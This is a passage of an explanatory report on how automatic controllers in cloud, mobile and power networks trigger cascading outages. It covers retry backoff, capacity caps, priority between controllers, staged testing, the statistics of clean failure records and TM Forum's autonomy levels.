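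At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought back the healthy capacity and stopped the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after the rest of the system had recovered. Switching failover off was right in this case because most of the capacity it had removed was healthy, but it left the load balancers with less automatic protection against a real location failure for four and a half hours. AWS planned to keep failover and limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove.

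Other automatic responses went wrong because they depended on systems that were failing. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces its machines when their credentials expire. During the disruption it started these replacements but could not get new machines, so some customers' databases stayed unavailable until the following morning. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but the account system it relied on was now returning incorrect responses. The site could bypass that system if it did not respond, but could not detect incorrect responses, so it locked out legitimate customers.

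T-Mobile and AWS both had trouble with health or overload controls that moved work away from parts of their systems that seemed unable to handle it, and both had to turn those controls off to recover. AWS engineers found the right control to turn off, but T-Mobile engineers first disabled a working link.

### Control programs with different goals

The three Enactors at AWS were copies of one program with a single purpose. Conflicts are more likely between programs with different purposes, and some mobile operators are building networks where such mixes will be common. In an open radio network, standard interfaces let an operator run control applications from several companies on a shared platform. One application might balance load between cells, another might save energy, and a third might protect the quality of video calls.

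Engineers sort the conflicts between these applications into three types. In a direct conflict, two applications change the same setting. For example, a load-balancing program and a program that prevents failed handovers may undo each other's changes to a cell's offset. The platform can detect this conflict before it does any harm, because both requests are for the same setting. It can then give one application priority or lock the setting for a while after each change.

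In an indirect conflict, the applications change different settings that affect the same thing. In the earlier handover example, a phone left a busy cell at −95 dBm for a quiet one at −98 dBm because a 6 dB offset made the quiet cell count as −92 dBm, just above the −93 dBm it needed. If an energy-saving application then cuts the quiet cell's power by 3 dB because that cell has few users, the cell counts as −95 dBm, and phones in the busy cell stop moving to it.

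The load-balancing application responds by raising the offset to 9 dB, and phones start moving again, now from a signal of −95 dBm to one of −101 dBm, which has a quarter of the power. If the quiet cell still has few users, the energy-saving application may cut its power again. Each application works correctly, but users get a weaker and weaker signal. A lock that keeps two applications from changing the same setting would not stop this, because each changes a different one. The platform can detect the conflict only if somebody has recorded that power and offset both determine where phones switch cells.

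An implicit conflict is harder to find because the applications change different settings for different purposes, and nobody has identified a connection between them. Suppose one application reserves airtime for machines in a factory. Other users in the cell get less airtime, so their phones take longer to exchange the messages needed for a handover. More calls drop, and the application that monitors dropped calls responds by changing timers that weren't causing the problem. Staff may notice such a conflict only by comparing measurements before and after each change. Testing the applications in pairs helps, but 20 applications make 190 pairs, and some conflicts may occur only when three applications interact or when traffic reaches a particular level.

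An experiment from another kind of network suggests that changing the order of actions can resolve some of these conflicts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular status messages, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and missed their messages, so the manager put these working servers to sleep too. Waking a replacement took longer than putting a server to sleep, so each exchange temporarily left fewer servers running and overloaded them. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

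The researchers reproduced these swings in 1,000 simulated runs with 40 servers. They then designed a manager that wakes the replacement first and delays the sleep command. The delay must exceed the time needed to wake a server plus the time the manager waits for a missing message. If these take 60 and 10 seconds, the delay must be more than 70 seconds. They proved that this manager would always return to the required number of servers, and the proof does not use the fact that overload caused the missing messages.

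The proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded once enough of them are active, and that crashed servers eventually recover. It covers only a model of the platform, and the researchers did not report running the new manager on the live one. Still, the same principle would help in the radio example. If the energy-saving application waited until the load-balancing application had finished moving phones, the cell would be busier and the energy-saving application might not cut the power at all. The principle would not help with an implicit conflict that nobody had noticed.

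### Verizon, January 2026

Much less is known about the Verizon outage of 14 January 2026, when millions of customers in the United States lost service for at least ten hours and many could not make calls or send texts. Verizon announced at 10:15 p.m. that it had resolved the outage. On 16 January, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Letter to Verizon* (2026) criticized the company for not giving the public a sufficient explanation. On 20 January, Verizon blamed a "software issue", promised a full review and said it had found no sign of a cyberattack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026).

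The FCC opened an inquiry on 28 January with *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), which asked for comments by 16 March. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December. The FCC reported on the T-Mobile outage in just over four months, and its *Incident Report* (2021) came out 15 days after a Verizon internet outage in January 2021. Operators must file their own outage reports with the FCC, but it presumes these to be confidential.

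"Software issue" could describe a single faulty update, a race condition like the one at AWS, or a registration storm. Verizon advised customers who still had no service to restart their phones. This advice is consistent with phones having stopped trying to register after repeated failures, but restarting also fixes many other problems.

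## Limits that stop one automatic response from triggering the next

Most automatic controllers respond to their own measurements, regardless of how many others are responding at the same time, so operators can limit when a controller acts, how much it changes and how soon it may act again. These limits work for both fixed rules and learned controllers, and unlike a runtime shield, most of them don't require predicting what an action will do. But a limit can also block a correct response that looks the same as a wrong one.

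### Spreading out retries

In the earlier example, a core could handle 1,000 registrations a second and normally received 600. After a ten-minute interruption, 360,000 devices were waiting to register. Each device tried again every 30 seconds, so the core completed almost no registrations.

Suppose instead that each waiting device retries once, at a random moment in the next ten minutes. This adds 600 attempts a second to the usual 600, and the total of 1,200 still exceeds the core's capacity. If the devices spread their retries over 20 minutes, they add only 300 a second, which brings the total to 900, and the queue clears.

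About 133,000 devices would still be waiting at the end of the ten-minute spread. If they went back to retrying every 30 seconds, the retry storm would resume, because in this example any backlog above 120,000 devices grows. If each device instead waited another random time of up to ten minutes, total demand would be about 820 requests a second and the core could clear the queue.

A device has no count of how many others are waiting, so it can't calculate the right delay, but it can double its wait after each failure. Starting from 30 seconds, the sixth wait lasts 16 minutes. If 360,000 devices each try once in 16 minutes, they add 375 attempts a second, which keeps the total just within the core's limit. However, a device may keep waiting for many minutes after the core has room for it, so engineers usually cap the wait. A low cap brings the overload back. With a cap of one minute, each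 second the core would receive 6,600 attempts and complete only about 380 registrations, while another 600 devices joined the queue.

The delays also need to be random, because devices that fail together and wait the same length of time will return together. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* also recommends random delays for scheduled tasks, but with each machine's delay staying the same every time, so that any overload recurs in a pattern engineers can recognise.

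AWS also gives each program a retry budget. Once the program has used up this budget, it can retry only at a fixed rate. Without such limits, retries multiply at each layer of a system. If a request passes through five layers and each makes three attempts, the database at the bottom can receive 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, attempts. A budget prevents this, but some requests will fail that would have succeeded with one more attempt.

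In mobile networks, the core can set the delays, since it can measure its own load. 3GPP's *Handling of NAS level mobility management congestion control* lets a congested 5G core refuse a phone and send it a waiting time. The core should choose waiting times that don't all end together. Restarting the phone doesn't cancel the wait, but the phone can still make emergency calls. For some requests, a phone that receives no waiting time picks one at random between 15 and 30 minutes, according to 3GPP's *List of system parameters*. In the example, this would spread the retries over 15 minutes and bring the load exactly to the core's limit.

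Staff can also limit registrations manually. In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks for about a day, which affected more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, reports that Rogers limited registrations while it restored service, to prevent a registration storm. It lifted the limit once every region looked healthy.

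### Caps on how much automation may remove

A cap on removal limits the total capacity a controller can take out of service. After the October 2025 disruption, AWS planned a cap of this kind for its load balancers, which it calls "velocity control". A similar cap already applies to zonal shift, a feature that lets customers move traffic away from a data-centre location. According to AWS's *Zonal shift for your Network Load Balancer*, customers can shift traffic away from only one location per load balancer.

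Suppose a load balancer has 20 servers that can each handle 100 requests a second. A health check reports 15 of them as faulty, but a cap lets the load balancer remove only six.

| Situation | Requests per second | Served without the cap | Served with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check is wrong and every server works | 1,200 | At most 500 | 1,200 |
| 15 servers are broken, at a busy hour | 1,200 | At most 500 | About 430 |
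| 15 servers are broken, at a quiet hour | 400 | 400 | About 140 |

The cap prevents an outage if the check is wrong, but if the servers really are broken, it keeps nine of them in use, and every request they receive fails. This makes little difference at a busy hour, because the five working servers could not have handled the load anyway. At a quiet hour, those five could have handled every request, so the cap causes most of the failures.

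A cap that depends on the load would work better here. The load balancer could remove servers as long as the rest could handle current demand, so it could remove all 15 at the quiet hour but only eight at the busy one. It would still need accurate measures of demand and of each server's capacity.

Devices can also limit how much information they accept. The Rogers outage began when staff deleted a filter on some routers. Those routers then flooded the core routers with routing information, and the core routers crashed within minutes. Xona Partners concluded that limiting how much routing information the core routers accepted could have prevented the failure. But if the limit is too low, a router may reject valid routes as the network grows.

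### Separate thresholds, waiting times and lockout

A controller that acts and reverses at the same threshold can switch back and forth. AWS's *Using load balancer target group health thresholds to improve availability* gives an example with three locations of ten servers each. When fewer than five servers in a location are healthy, the load balancer sends that location's traffic to the other two. When five are healthy, the traffic returns. If four servers are healthy and a fifth alternately passes and fails its checks, the fifth can cause the location's traffic to move away and return repeatedly.

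If traffic returned only when eight servers were healthy, that server could no longer do this, but a location with seven working servers would remain unused. The grid controller that Zetto and colleagues tested has a similar gap, between 98% and 75% of a line's limit.

Waiting times filter out brief faults. AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group* describes a program that waits a few minutes after a failed status check before it treats a server as unhealthy. But if one of ten equally loaded servers is broken, about 10% of requests fail during a three-minute wait. A wait before reversing an action also helps. AWS guidance that Cloudaware reproduces lists two common mistakes, which are failover that reacts too readily and moving work back without a waiting period. It also warns against automatic repairs that don't notify staff, because nobody then learns that a component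 keeps failing.

Lockout stops a device from repeating an action after a set number of attempts. The power line that faulted in Virginia in July 2024 locked out after three reclosing attempts at each end, which prevented it from re-energising the fault indefinitely. The disadvantage is that a line stays out until staff return it to service, even if a branch that caused the fault falls clear after the last attempt.

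The dip counters at the Virginia data centres were also a form of lockout. They protected each building but took many of them off the grid together. Engineers therefore need to check whether the grid can cope if many devices lock out at once.

### Freezing the last good configuration

When a controller loses its data, it can keep the last settings that worked. During the AWS disruption, virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, even though the system that managed their servers had failed. Incorrect data are harder to handle than missing data. In Krentsel and colleagues' case, for example, the map lacked a third of the network's capacity.

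A controller can therefore also freeze when new data look implausible. For example, it could reject any map that shows at least 20% less capacity than the last one, unless the routers have also reported broken links. This would have blocked the faulty map. But if a flood had destroyed a third of the links and stopped the routers from reporting it, the controller would have rejected a correct map and kept planning traffic for links that no longer existed.

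Frozen settings also become less suitable as conditions change, as happened with the direct-current link between Spain and France. A freeze should therefore have a time limit and alert staff when it starts. It should apply only to slow controllers that choose settings, because a relay that stopped responding to short circuits would be dangerous.

### Division into regions or islands

Dividing a network limits how far a fault can spread, even if no controller recognises the fault. Rogers ran its mobile and fixed services through one core, so both failed together. Xona Partners consider this a common compromise between cost and performance, not a design flaw, but they support the company's decision to build a second core. With two cores, each service needs its own equipment and spare capacity. Rogers told the Canadian regulator, the CRTC, that it had fully implemented the review's recommendations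 by July 2025, according to a filing listed on the regulator's *General Information* page. The filing treats splitting the core as a separate project.

A system that regions share can undermine the division between them. During the AWS disruption, some customers of the data-analysis service Redshift could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. AWS traces this to a defect that made Redshift look up user groups through an account service in Northern Virginia. Automatic controllers can also spread a problem between regions, as T-Mobile's overload controls did when they passed excess signalling to other regions.

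A power grid can split into islands, but each island must then balance its own production and demand. For example, if an area that uses 1,000 MW and imports 200 MW of it separates from the grid, it must immediately disconnect 200 MW of demand or generate that much more. Planners therefore prefer boundaries that little power crosses, although the flows at the moment of a fault may differ from those they studied.

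### Priority between controllers

When two controllers try to make conflicting changes, a ranking can decide which one acts. A mobile operator might rank emergency calls first, then stable connections, then energy saving. Under this ranking, the energy-saving program could not reduce a cell's power while the load-balancing program was moving phones to that cell, so in a busy area it might never reduce power at all. Controllers also have to check the ranking just before each change, unlike the AWS program that compared two address plans only once.

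AWS's health thresholds trigger two automatic responses, and AWS doesn't allow the second to start before the first. In the example with ten servers per location, traffic moves to other locations when fewer than five servers are healthy. If clients keep sending requests to the failing location and fewer than three servers there are healthy, the load balancer uses all ten, including those that failed their health checks. This order makes sense because healthy servers elsewhere are a better choice than nearby ones that may be broken.

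Controllers can also be ordered by speed. *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a radio network where AI agents built on language models set the policy for handling surges and a fixed-rule program applies it. This keeps the agents' slow and possibly faulty reasoning out of the fastest control loop, but the program still applies a bad policy if the agents choose one.

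### Reserved spare capacity

Failover works only if the remaining equipment can handle the extra load. If three locations share traffic equally and one fails, each of the other two has to carry 50% more. Each location can therefore use at most two thirds of its capacity on an ordinary day, which leaves at least a third idle.

Adding capacity after a surge starts is cheaper but often too late. Chatzimiltis and colleagues estimate that an event with 83,664 people could produce about 279 phone registrations a second for a minute. Their simulated pool of 16 servers can handle about 459 a second, or 29 per server. Suppose only four servers are running when the surge starts, and new ones start one at a time, each taking 30 seconds. By the end of the minute, about 9,000 of the roughly 16,700 phones would still be waiting, even if none repeated its request.

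One study proves that when a surge exceeds the available capacity and new servers take time to start, no purely reactive method can avoid a backlog. In the study's simulations, an AI agent that read about events in a calendar and started servers early performed almost as well as a full pool while using a quarter of its capacity. The rule-based program used for comparison had no calendar, so much of the advantage may come from the calendar rather than the language model. A calendar can't predict a cut cable, so operators still need a permanent reserve or a way to delay some devices.

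The simulated rule-based program also treats every surge as an attack and starts filtering registrations. The filter drops some legitimate phones, which is acceptable during an attack but unnecessary when the surge comes from a crowd leaving a stadium.

### Staying connected without damaging equipment

Some relays in Spain disconnected power plants too early. Relays can be set to wait longer or tolerate higher voltages, but only as far as the equipment allows. Suppose a plant's electronics can withstand 120% of normal voltage for one second, and the grid's voltage controls need 0.4 seconds to bring it down. A relay delay of, say, 0.7 seconds would then keep the plant connected without damaging it. If the electronics can withstand that voltage for only 0.2 seconds, no delay can both keep the plant connected and protect it, so someone has to pay for sturdier equipment or faster voltage control.

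Giving plants different delays before they disconnect can help when the frequency is too high, because each plant that disconnects lowers it and later ones may be able to stay connected. In Spain, however, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage further, so different delays alone would mainly have slowed the chain of disconnections.

Owners also have little reason to choose wide settings, because they pay for damage to their own equipment while others bear most of the cost of a blackout. This is a good argument for making ride-through mandatory, provided that regulators check what existing equipment can withstand. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that the Texas regulator unanimously adopted its rules for data centres on 9 July 2026 to avoid cascading outages. In June, FERC had raised concerns that PJM's rules for large loads specified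 neither ride-through requirements nor how quickly sites could change their demand, according to PJM (2026).

### What a usable off switch needs

If the other limits fail, staff may have to turn the automation off, so they need a way to reach it when the network is down. Rogers's engineers managed their routers through the same core network that had crashed. Many of them also relied on the company's own phone and internet service, so Rogers had to send them SIM cards from other operators. The engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they couldn't read the failed routers' error logs.

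T-Mobile's engineers also lost remote access when they shut down the wrong link. AWS had to restore key internal tools with temporary fixes before its recovery could go further. FCC guidance recommends management connections that still work when one physical link fails, but such connections would not have been enough at Rogers, where the whole core was down. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. A second route costs money, and it needs strong security of its own because it gives attackers another way in.

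Staff also need to know what state the network will be in after they turn something off. Disabling automatic failover was safe at AWS because it returned healthy servers to use, but turning off a grid's load-shedding relays during a shortage could cause a collapse. At Rogers, staff had trouble deciding which of several configuration changes from the night of the outage to reverse. A saved configuration known to work and a tested way to return to it would make this decision easier.

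The safe state may also differ between parts of the network. Rogers's radio sites kept transmitting after the core failed, so many phones stayed attached to them instead of switching to another operator for emergency calls. Turning off the transmitters might have let those phones switch, but some emergency calls still got through on Rogers's older 2G and 3G networks whenever the core briefly recovered.

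Finally, staff have to be able to run the network without the automation for as long as it is off. They can adjust a few generators by phone, but they can't do the work of thousands of relays. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of address records, which programs update as servers come and go. AWS engineers could repair the broken records by hand, but they could not have kept every record up to date that way for long.

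## How automatic responses are tested before and after they go live

A cap or a waiting time protects a network only if engineers have set it correctly. A wrong setting may have no effect until something else fails, as T-Mobile's incorrect link weights did no harm until a fibre link went down. Operators can look for such errors in stages, starting with tests that can't affect customers and ending on the live network. For power grids, *Advanced Testing Chain Supporting the Validation of Smart Grid Systems and Technologies* (2018) proposes simulating a controller, then connecting the real device to a simulated grid, then adding real power equipment, and finally testing it in the field.

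### Checking a configuration before applying it

A colleague who reviews a planned change can spot a bad idea, but nobody can work out by hand how thousands of lines of settings will interact. A configuration checker calculates this. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes Hoyan, the checker that Alibaba Cloud uses on the network of more than 2,000 routers between its data centres. Engineers enter the commands they plan to send and state the intended result, for example that all traffic on one path should move to another. Hoyan simulates the routes and traffic after the change and gives examples of any that do not match the intended result.

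In one case, engineers wanted to move traffic to a new router. Two other routers had a rule that blocked routes from the new one, and both were supposed to have a second rule that would allow those routes once the block was deleted. One of them lacked the second rule, which made no difference while the block was in place. Hoyan's simulation showed that deleting the block would send that router's traffic on a detour through the old router and overload a link.

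Yuan and colleagues report that misconfiguration fell from 56% to 5% of the company's network incidents. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale*, report a share of about 30% over three years in between. By then Hoyan prevented most errors that stopped traffic from reaching its destination, but more than 90% of the remaining outages from misconfiguration involved traffic load, so the company added traffic load to its checks. An increase in other incidents could also have lowered the share, but they would have had to become about 24 times as frequent to explain the whole drop.

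Hoyan checks only what engineers remember to specify. One engineer described an intended change correctly but forgot to specify that all other routes should stay the same. The plan passed the check, other routes changed too, and staff had to reverse it. Hoyan also leaves out some settings, such as the maximum packet size. A checker of this kind could find the wrong link weights that isolated Atlanta from the rest of T-Mobile's 4G network, but not the registration storm that followed, because it simulates routers and not phones that retry.

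### Simulating failures

In the earlier example of five routers, a link cost wrongly set to 2 instead of 20 had no effect until another link failed. Engineers can find this error with a simulation that removes each link in turn and recalculates the load on the others. Grid planners do the same to check N-1 security.

There are far more combinations of failures than single failures, so Li and colleagues' program tested only the sets that engineers named, such as links they planned to take out for maintenance. It covered every minute over a period of hours because traffic varies widely. Over three days, the load on one link ranged from 10% to 50% of its capacity.

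Yuan and colleagues report that Hoyan can now check every combination of failures up to a chosen number. These checks revealed about five weaknesses in the live network, whose causes included configuration errors, layout flaws and unexpected maintenance.

Simulations that calculate where traffic or power will flow once the network has settled can reveal a cascade of overloads, but not cascades that depend on timing. Spain's grid passed its N-1 calculations on the morning of the blackout, and the address error at AWS occurred only because one program was much slower than another.

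### Connecting real controllers to a simulated network

A simulated controller does only what its programmers expect the real one to do, so engineers also connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the network in real time. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, the computer sends measurements to the controller, which sends back commands. The computer then calculates their effect and sends new measurements. *Evaluation of Centralized Model-Based FLISR in a Lab Setup* (Velaga, Prabakar and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler version for software alone and a more complex one that includes power equipment such as inverters and batteries.

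Mendoza (2022), in *FLISR in the Presence of DERs*, tested a commercial FLISR program on a simulated copy of a rural grid in Georgia by replaying a real fault from August 2020. The program closed the tie switch five seconds after the fault. It had estimated the load to be transferred at about 2.3 megavolt-amperes, a unit that also counts reactive power, and the switch then carried about 2.2 MW.

The estimate was good, but the neighbouring feeder had almost 13 MVA of spare capacity, so even a very poor estimate would not have caused an overload. The test therefore provides little evidence about the cascade in which a transfer trips the neighbouring feeder. Mendoza left for later the case in which local generators disconnect, which makes this cascade most likely.

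The test equipment can also cause errors. T&D World's *Next-Gen Fault Location* describes a laboratory test of sensors that locate faults on distribution lines. The researchers simulated 26 faults without telling the manufacturer where they were, and the system located them with an overall accuracy of 156 metres. It did worse on one of the three phases, probably because of how the researchers had wired the sensors to the simulator. All 26 were simple faults between one wire and the ground, so the result may not hold for more complicated ones.

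### Why separate tests miss interactions

A laboratory can test a solar inverter by connecting it to an ideal source, which holds whatever voltage the engineers choose. If they raise the voltage to 112% of normal and the inverter disconnects as its settings require, it passes. The source stays at 112% after the inverter disconnects, whereas in Spain each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others. *Benchmark Study of Transient Stability* (2025) compared this kind of test on solar inverters with one in which the inverter can affect the voltage. It found the ideal source cheap and convenient but unable to reproduce the feedback between an inverter and the grid.

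The power line and the data centres in Virginia would also have passed separate tests in 2024. To reveal the problem, a test would have had to apply the voltage dips caused by the line's reclosing schedule to the data centres' dip counters.

Testing all the devices together would be impractical, so PAC World, a magazine for protection engineers, recommends choosing a scenario first and then testing only the devices that take part in it. This can reveal mistakes in settings, communication and logic that tests of single devices miss. But engineers have to know which devices interact, and this is difficult when different companies own them.

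### Running a copy of the whole network

A communication network is largely software, so its operator can run a copy of it. In a 2019 talk at NANOG, an association of North American network operators, Microsoft described a replica of about 5,000 routers. The replica ran the real configurations and router software on virtual hardware, and engineers used it to rehearse major migrations. They found more than 50 bugs in configurations, scripts, router software and their own procedures, and estimated that finding them had prevented at least five outages. The actual migrations caused no incidents.

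Some bugs in Microsoft's switch software appeared only at full scale. Data Center Knowledge reports that the software's developers had missed several in tests of individual parts and on a small test network. One kind caused a crash after several connections between routers had repeatedly dropped and returned.

Such a replica can reveal how a fault spreads from router to router. It won't reveal hardware defects, and it can reveal a retry storm only if engineers also simulate the customers. It is also expensive. Li and colleagues cite a cost of $100 an hour to emulate one data centre. Suitable software may also be unavailable, as Alibaba could not get it from every manufacturer of its routers.

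A copy also becomes misleading when the real network changes. Every day, Alibaba compares Hoyan's simulated routes and loads with measurements from the live network. The comparisons have helped engineers find 16 previously unknown differences in how manufacturers' routers behave.

Baggu's *Advanced Distribution Grid Controls Test Bed Overview* reports on a test of voltage-control software at a US national laboratory. The software let the voltage leave its limits many times when it used a poor model of the grid. With the best model, it did so far less often and also switched equipment far less.

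A digital twin stays closer to the real grid if it is updated with live data. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) recommends such twins for rehearsing events that would be too dangerous to try on a live grid, such as an attack that sends false data from several substations at once.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a program receives live data and makes recommendations that are not carried out. This shows how it copes with noisy and missing measurements. Krentsel and colleagues ran their input checker this way for four weeks, and it raised no false alarms. If the program checked the data every five minutes, it would make 8,064 checks in that time. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would then produce about 81 false alarms, and staff would probably start to ignore them.

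Shadow operation suits this program particularly well because the program only raises alarms, whereas a controller changes the network. For example, the load-balancing program moved phones to a quiet cell, filled it up and then moved them back. In shadow operation, its recommendation to make the first move would look correct every time, because no phones would move and the cell would stay quiet. Staff can therefore use shadow operation to find bad responses to the present state of the network, but not cascades that the controller's own actions would start.

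### Release to a small area

The next step is to let the controller act in a small part of the network. GE Vernova's *What is Self-Healing Grid Technology?* describes a utility that first tried FLISR on a small group of feeders, where staff approved each plan. Within six months, the utility extended it to all its feeders, more than 1,000 in total. GE Vernova sells the software and doesn't say how many faults the trial covered.

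Short trials reveal much more about software that handles constant traffic than about software that responds to faults, because faults on any one power feeder are rare. Suppose a trial covers ten feeders with three faults each per year, and the software makes a serious mistake in one operation out of 100. The chance of seeing the mistake in a year is only about 26%. If a telecommunication operator's software made mistakes at the same rate in a trial area handling 1,000 requests a second, the operator would probably see one within a second.

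Automatic rollback restores the previous version if errors in the trial area rise above a limit. Alibaba also uses Hoyan to check changes after they go live by comparing the simulated result with the real network. The simulation must finish within minutes so that staff can reverse the change in time.

Rollback works best if the trial area is fully separate from the rest of the network. In Krentsel and colleagues' example, the faulty update went to only some of the regional programs. A central program then combined their incomplete maps with the rest, so the resulting map was missing a third of the network's capacity and the error affected the whole network. Reversing an update also doesn't clear a backlog, so a retry storm that the update started can continue under the old version.

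### Injecting faults on purpose

Some automatic responses act so rarely that engineers have to create a fault to test them. On a live communication network, they might switch off a server or link at a quiet hour, with staff ready to restore it. This can reveal hidden dependencies, such as management tools that stop working when a certain link is down. T-Mobile's engineers discovered that dependency during a real outage.

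The size of the injected fault affects the test result. In the example of phones registering with a mobile core, the network recovered from a three-minute interruption but not from a four-minute one. An operator that injected only three-minute faults, or tested only at night when the core receives fewer requests, would wrongly conclude that the design was safe.

Engineers can inject larger faults in a simulation. Krentsel and colleagues altered the data that their checker received. The checker detected every case in which the demand figures were wrong by 5% or more, and it raised no false alarms with up to 30% of the router measurements missing or corrupted. These results cover only the kinds of error that the researchers thought to inject.

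Grid operators can experiment less freely, because a deliberate short circuit would disturb customers and could damage equipment. However, NERC recommends changing the voltage when a data centre first connects, which is a mild form of live fault injection.

### Testing the recovery

Most tests start with a healthy network and add a fault. After an outage, the conditions a controller must handle are different, such as long queues, expired records and customers who all return at once. AWS had tested its server-management system at large scale before October 2025, but had no established procedure for recovering the system when it collapsed after the database was repaired. AWS has since planned to add tests of that recovery process.

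Restarting a power grid also differs from running one normally. GE Digital's *DRZC Independent System Testing* (2023) describes tests of a British controller that restores power after a blackout. The controller first starts a small island of local generators and customers, then extends supply to the transmission grid. Because the island has so little spinning mass, its frequency changes sharply whenever customers reconnect. The controller therefore updates every 20 milliseconds and uses a battery or an adjustable load to rebalance supply and demand.

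Engineers connected the real controller to simulated grids in two laboratories and fixed the control instabilities that the tests exposed. The second laboratory, which was independent of the manufacturer, GE, also delayed the controller's messages by tens of milliseconds while a 10 MW load connected. The delays interrupted the data link until engineers changed its settings. GE's own tests had not included such delays, which is a good reason to have someone else test a controller as well.

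GE Digital recommends against repeating the independent tests for each new area with a similar grid. Skipping them would save a lot of work, but someone has to decide which differences between areas matter. An area with slower communication links, for example, should probably be tested separately.

### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to the network as it was when it was tested. Of the risks that Hoyan detected in planned changes in 2024, 15.6% came from errors already present on routers that nobody intended to change. T-Mobile's registration error had also been in its network for months.

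Alibaba therefore simulates its live configuration every day and runs dozens of checks, such as whether all routers in a group have the same routes. These checks have found tens of high-risk problems. They can detect a dangerous combination of old and new settings before a fault triggers it, but only within the company's own network. A data centre's owner might change its backup-power settings without the grid operator's knowledge, and the operator's daily checks would still use the old ones.

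### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller has worked *n* times without a failure. If each operation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

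After 3,000 operations without a failure, the operator can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. In a year with 10,000 operations, there could still be about ten failures. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise that upper limit to about 1 in 630.

Most published records are much shorter. The table gives the bound for each one if no operation had failed. It uses the exact formula, which gives slightly lower values than 3/*n* when *n* is small.

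| Record | Trials | Upper bound if none failed |
|---|---|---|
| Malik's two-level controller with a shield, after simulated line outages | 20 | 14% |
| FLISR at one of GE Vernova's customers in a year | 32 | 9% |
| FLISR at five US utilities in a year | 266 | 1.1% |
| The example above | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even these bounds may be too favourable. GE Vernova reports 32 successful events but not how many attempts failed, and the U.S. Department of Energy studied the 266 operations to measure their benefits, not to test safety.

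The formula also assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose the 3,000 operations were spread evenly over 60 storms, 50 in each. If an error in the software's load estimates would spoil all 50 operations in a storm, the operator has only 60 independent trials, and the bound is about 5% per storm. The actual number of independent trials may lie anywhere between 60 and 3,000. Engineers can't determine it from a record with no failures, because they need failures to measure how often they occur together.

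Shared errors also change the size of an outage. If 1,000 sites each fail on average once in 1,000 years, and they fail independently, about one site fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is roughly one in nine million. If a shared software error causes every failure, all 1,000 sites fail together, on average once in 1,000 years. The failure rate per site is the same in both cases, so a bound on that rate isn't enough to distinguish them.

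Identical software and settings make it more likely that several sites will fail together. Forrester's *Verizon Outage Reignites Reliability Concerns* notes that modern networks can send one update to hundreds or thousands of devices at once, and recommends simulating the update first. After an update, part of the count of past operations also has to start again, because those operations tested the old version. Operators can reduce the risk of shared failures by updating sites at different times. They can also use different software for the main controller and its backup, although this gives them more products to maintain.

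### Extra tests for learned controllers

Engineers can test a fixed rule just below and just above its threshold and know what it will do on either side. A trained model may respond to a small change in measurements with a completely different action, so it needs tests under many more conditions, including ones absent from its training.

Tests under normal conditions can be very misleading. Malik's single-level controller without a shield lasted an average of 164 out of 200 steps under normal conditions, but only about 50 when the tests began with the forced loss of a line. Operators should therefore report results for rare and severe conditions separately, because a yearly average made up mostly of easy hours could hide a failure in the few difficult ones.

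The network also changes after training. Once a new line is added, a switching action that used to relieve an overload can cause one instead. To catch this, operators can save past emergencies and rerun them on an updated simulation whenever the network changes. Retraining may fix the problem, but it produces a different controller, so the old record of clean operations no longer applies. A controller that kept learning while in service would never build up a long record for any one version.

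Benchmark grids are another weak point in testing. Malik describes the larger test grid as having 118 buses, or connection points, but also gives it 59 transmission lines. That many lines can join at most 60 points into one grid, so the test grid probably had fewer than 118 buses. A real transmission grid can have thousands of substations, and its protection relays act within fractions of a second, while a step in these simulations usually represents five minutes. Before a learned controller switches real lines, the grid's operator would need to test it on a detailed model of the grid connected to the real relays, then run it in shadow operation, without control of the grid, through at least one summer and winter.

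## How much autonomy to grant, and who supervises it

Even a well-tested controller will sometimes be wrong, so an operator has to decide which actions the controller may take alone and how staff should supervise it. Telecommunication companies have a common scale, from 0 to 5, for describing how much autonomy they grant. TM Forum, which maintains the scale, also certifies the level that operators reach in particular tasks.

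### TM Forum's six levels

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides running a network into five tasks: noticing what is happening (awareness), working out why (analysis), choosing a response (decision), carrying it out (execution) and setting the goal (intent). The network's level of autonomy depends on whether people or the system perform each task.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
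|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

Suppose a radio cell fails. At Level 2, a program might restart it by a fixed rule. At Level 3, the program could suggest that neighbouring cells cover the gap, and staff would help decide. At Level 4, the program would decide alone, but people would still help set goals such as how much coverage to maintain.

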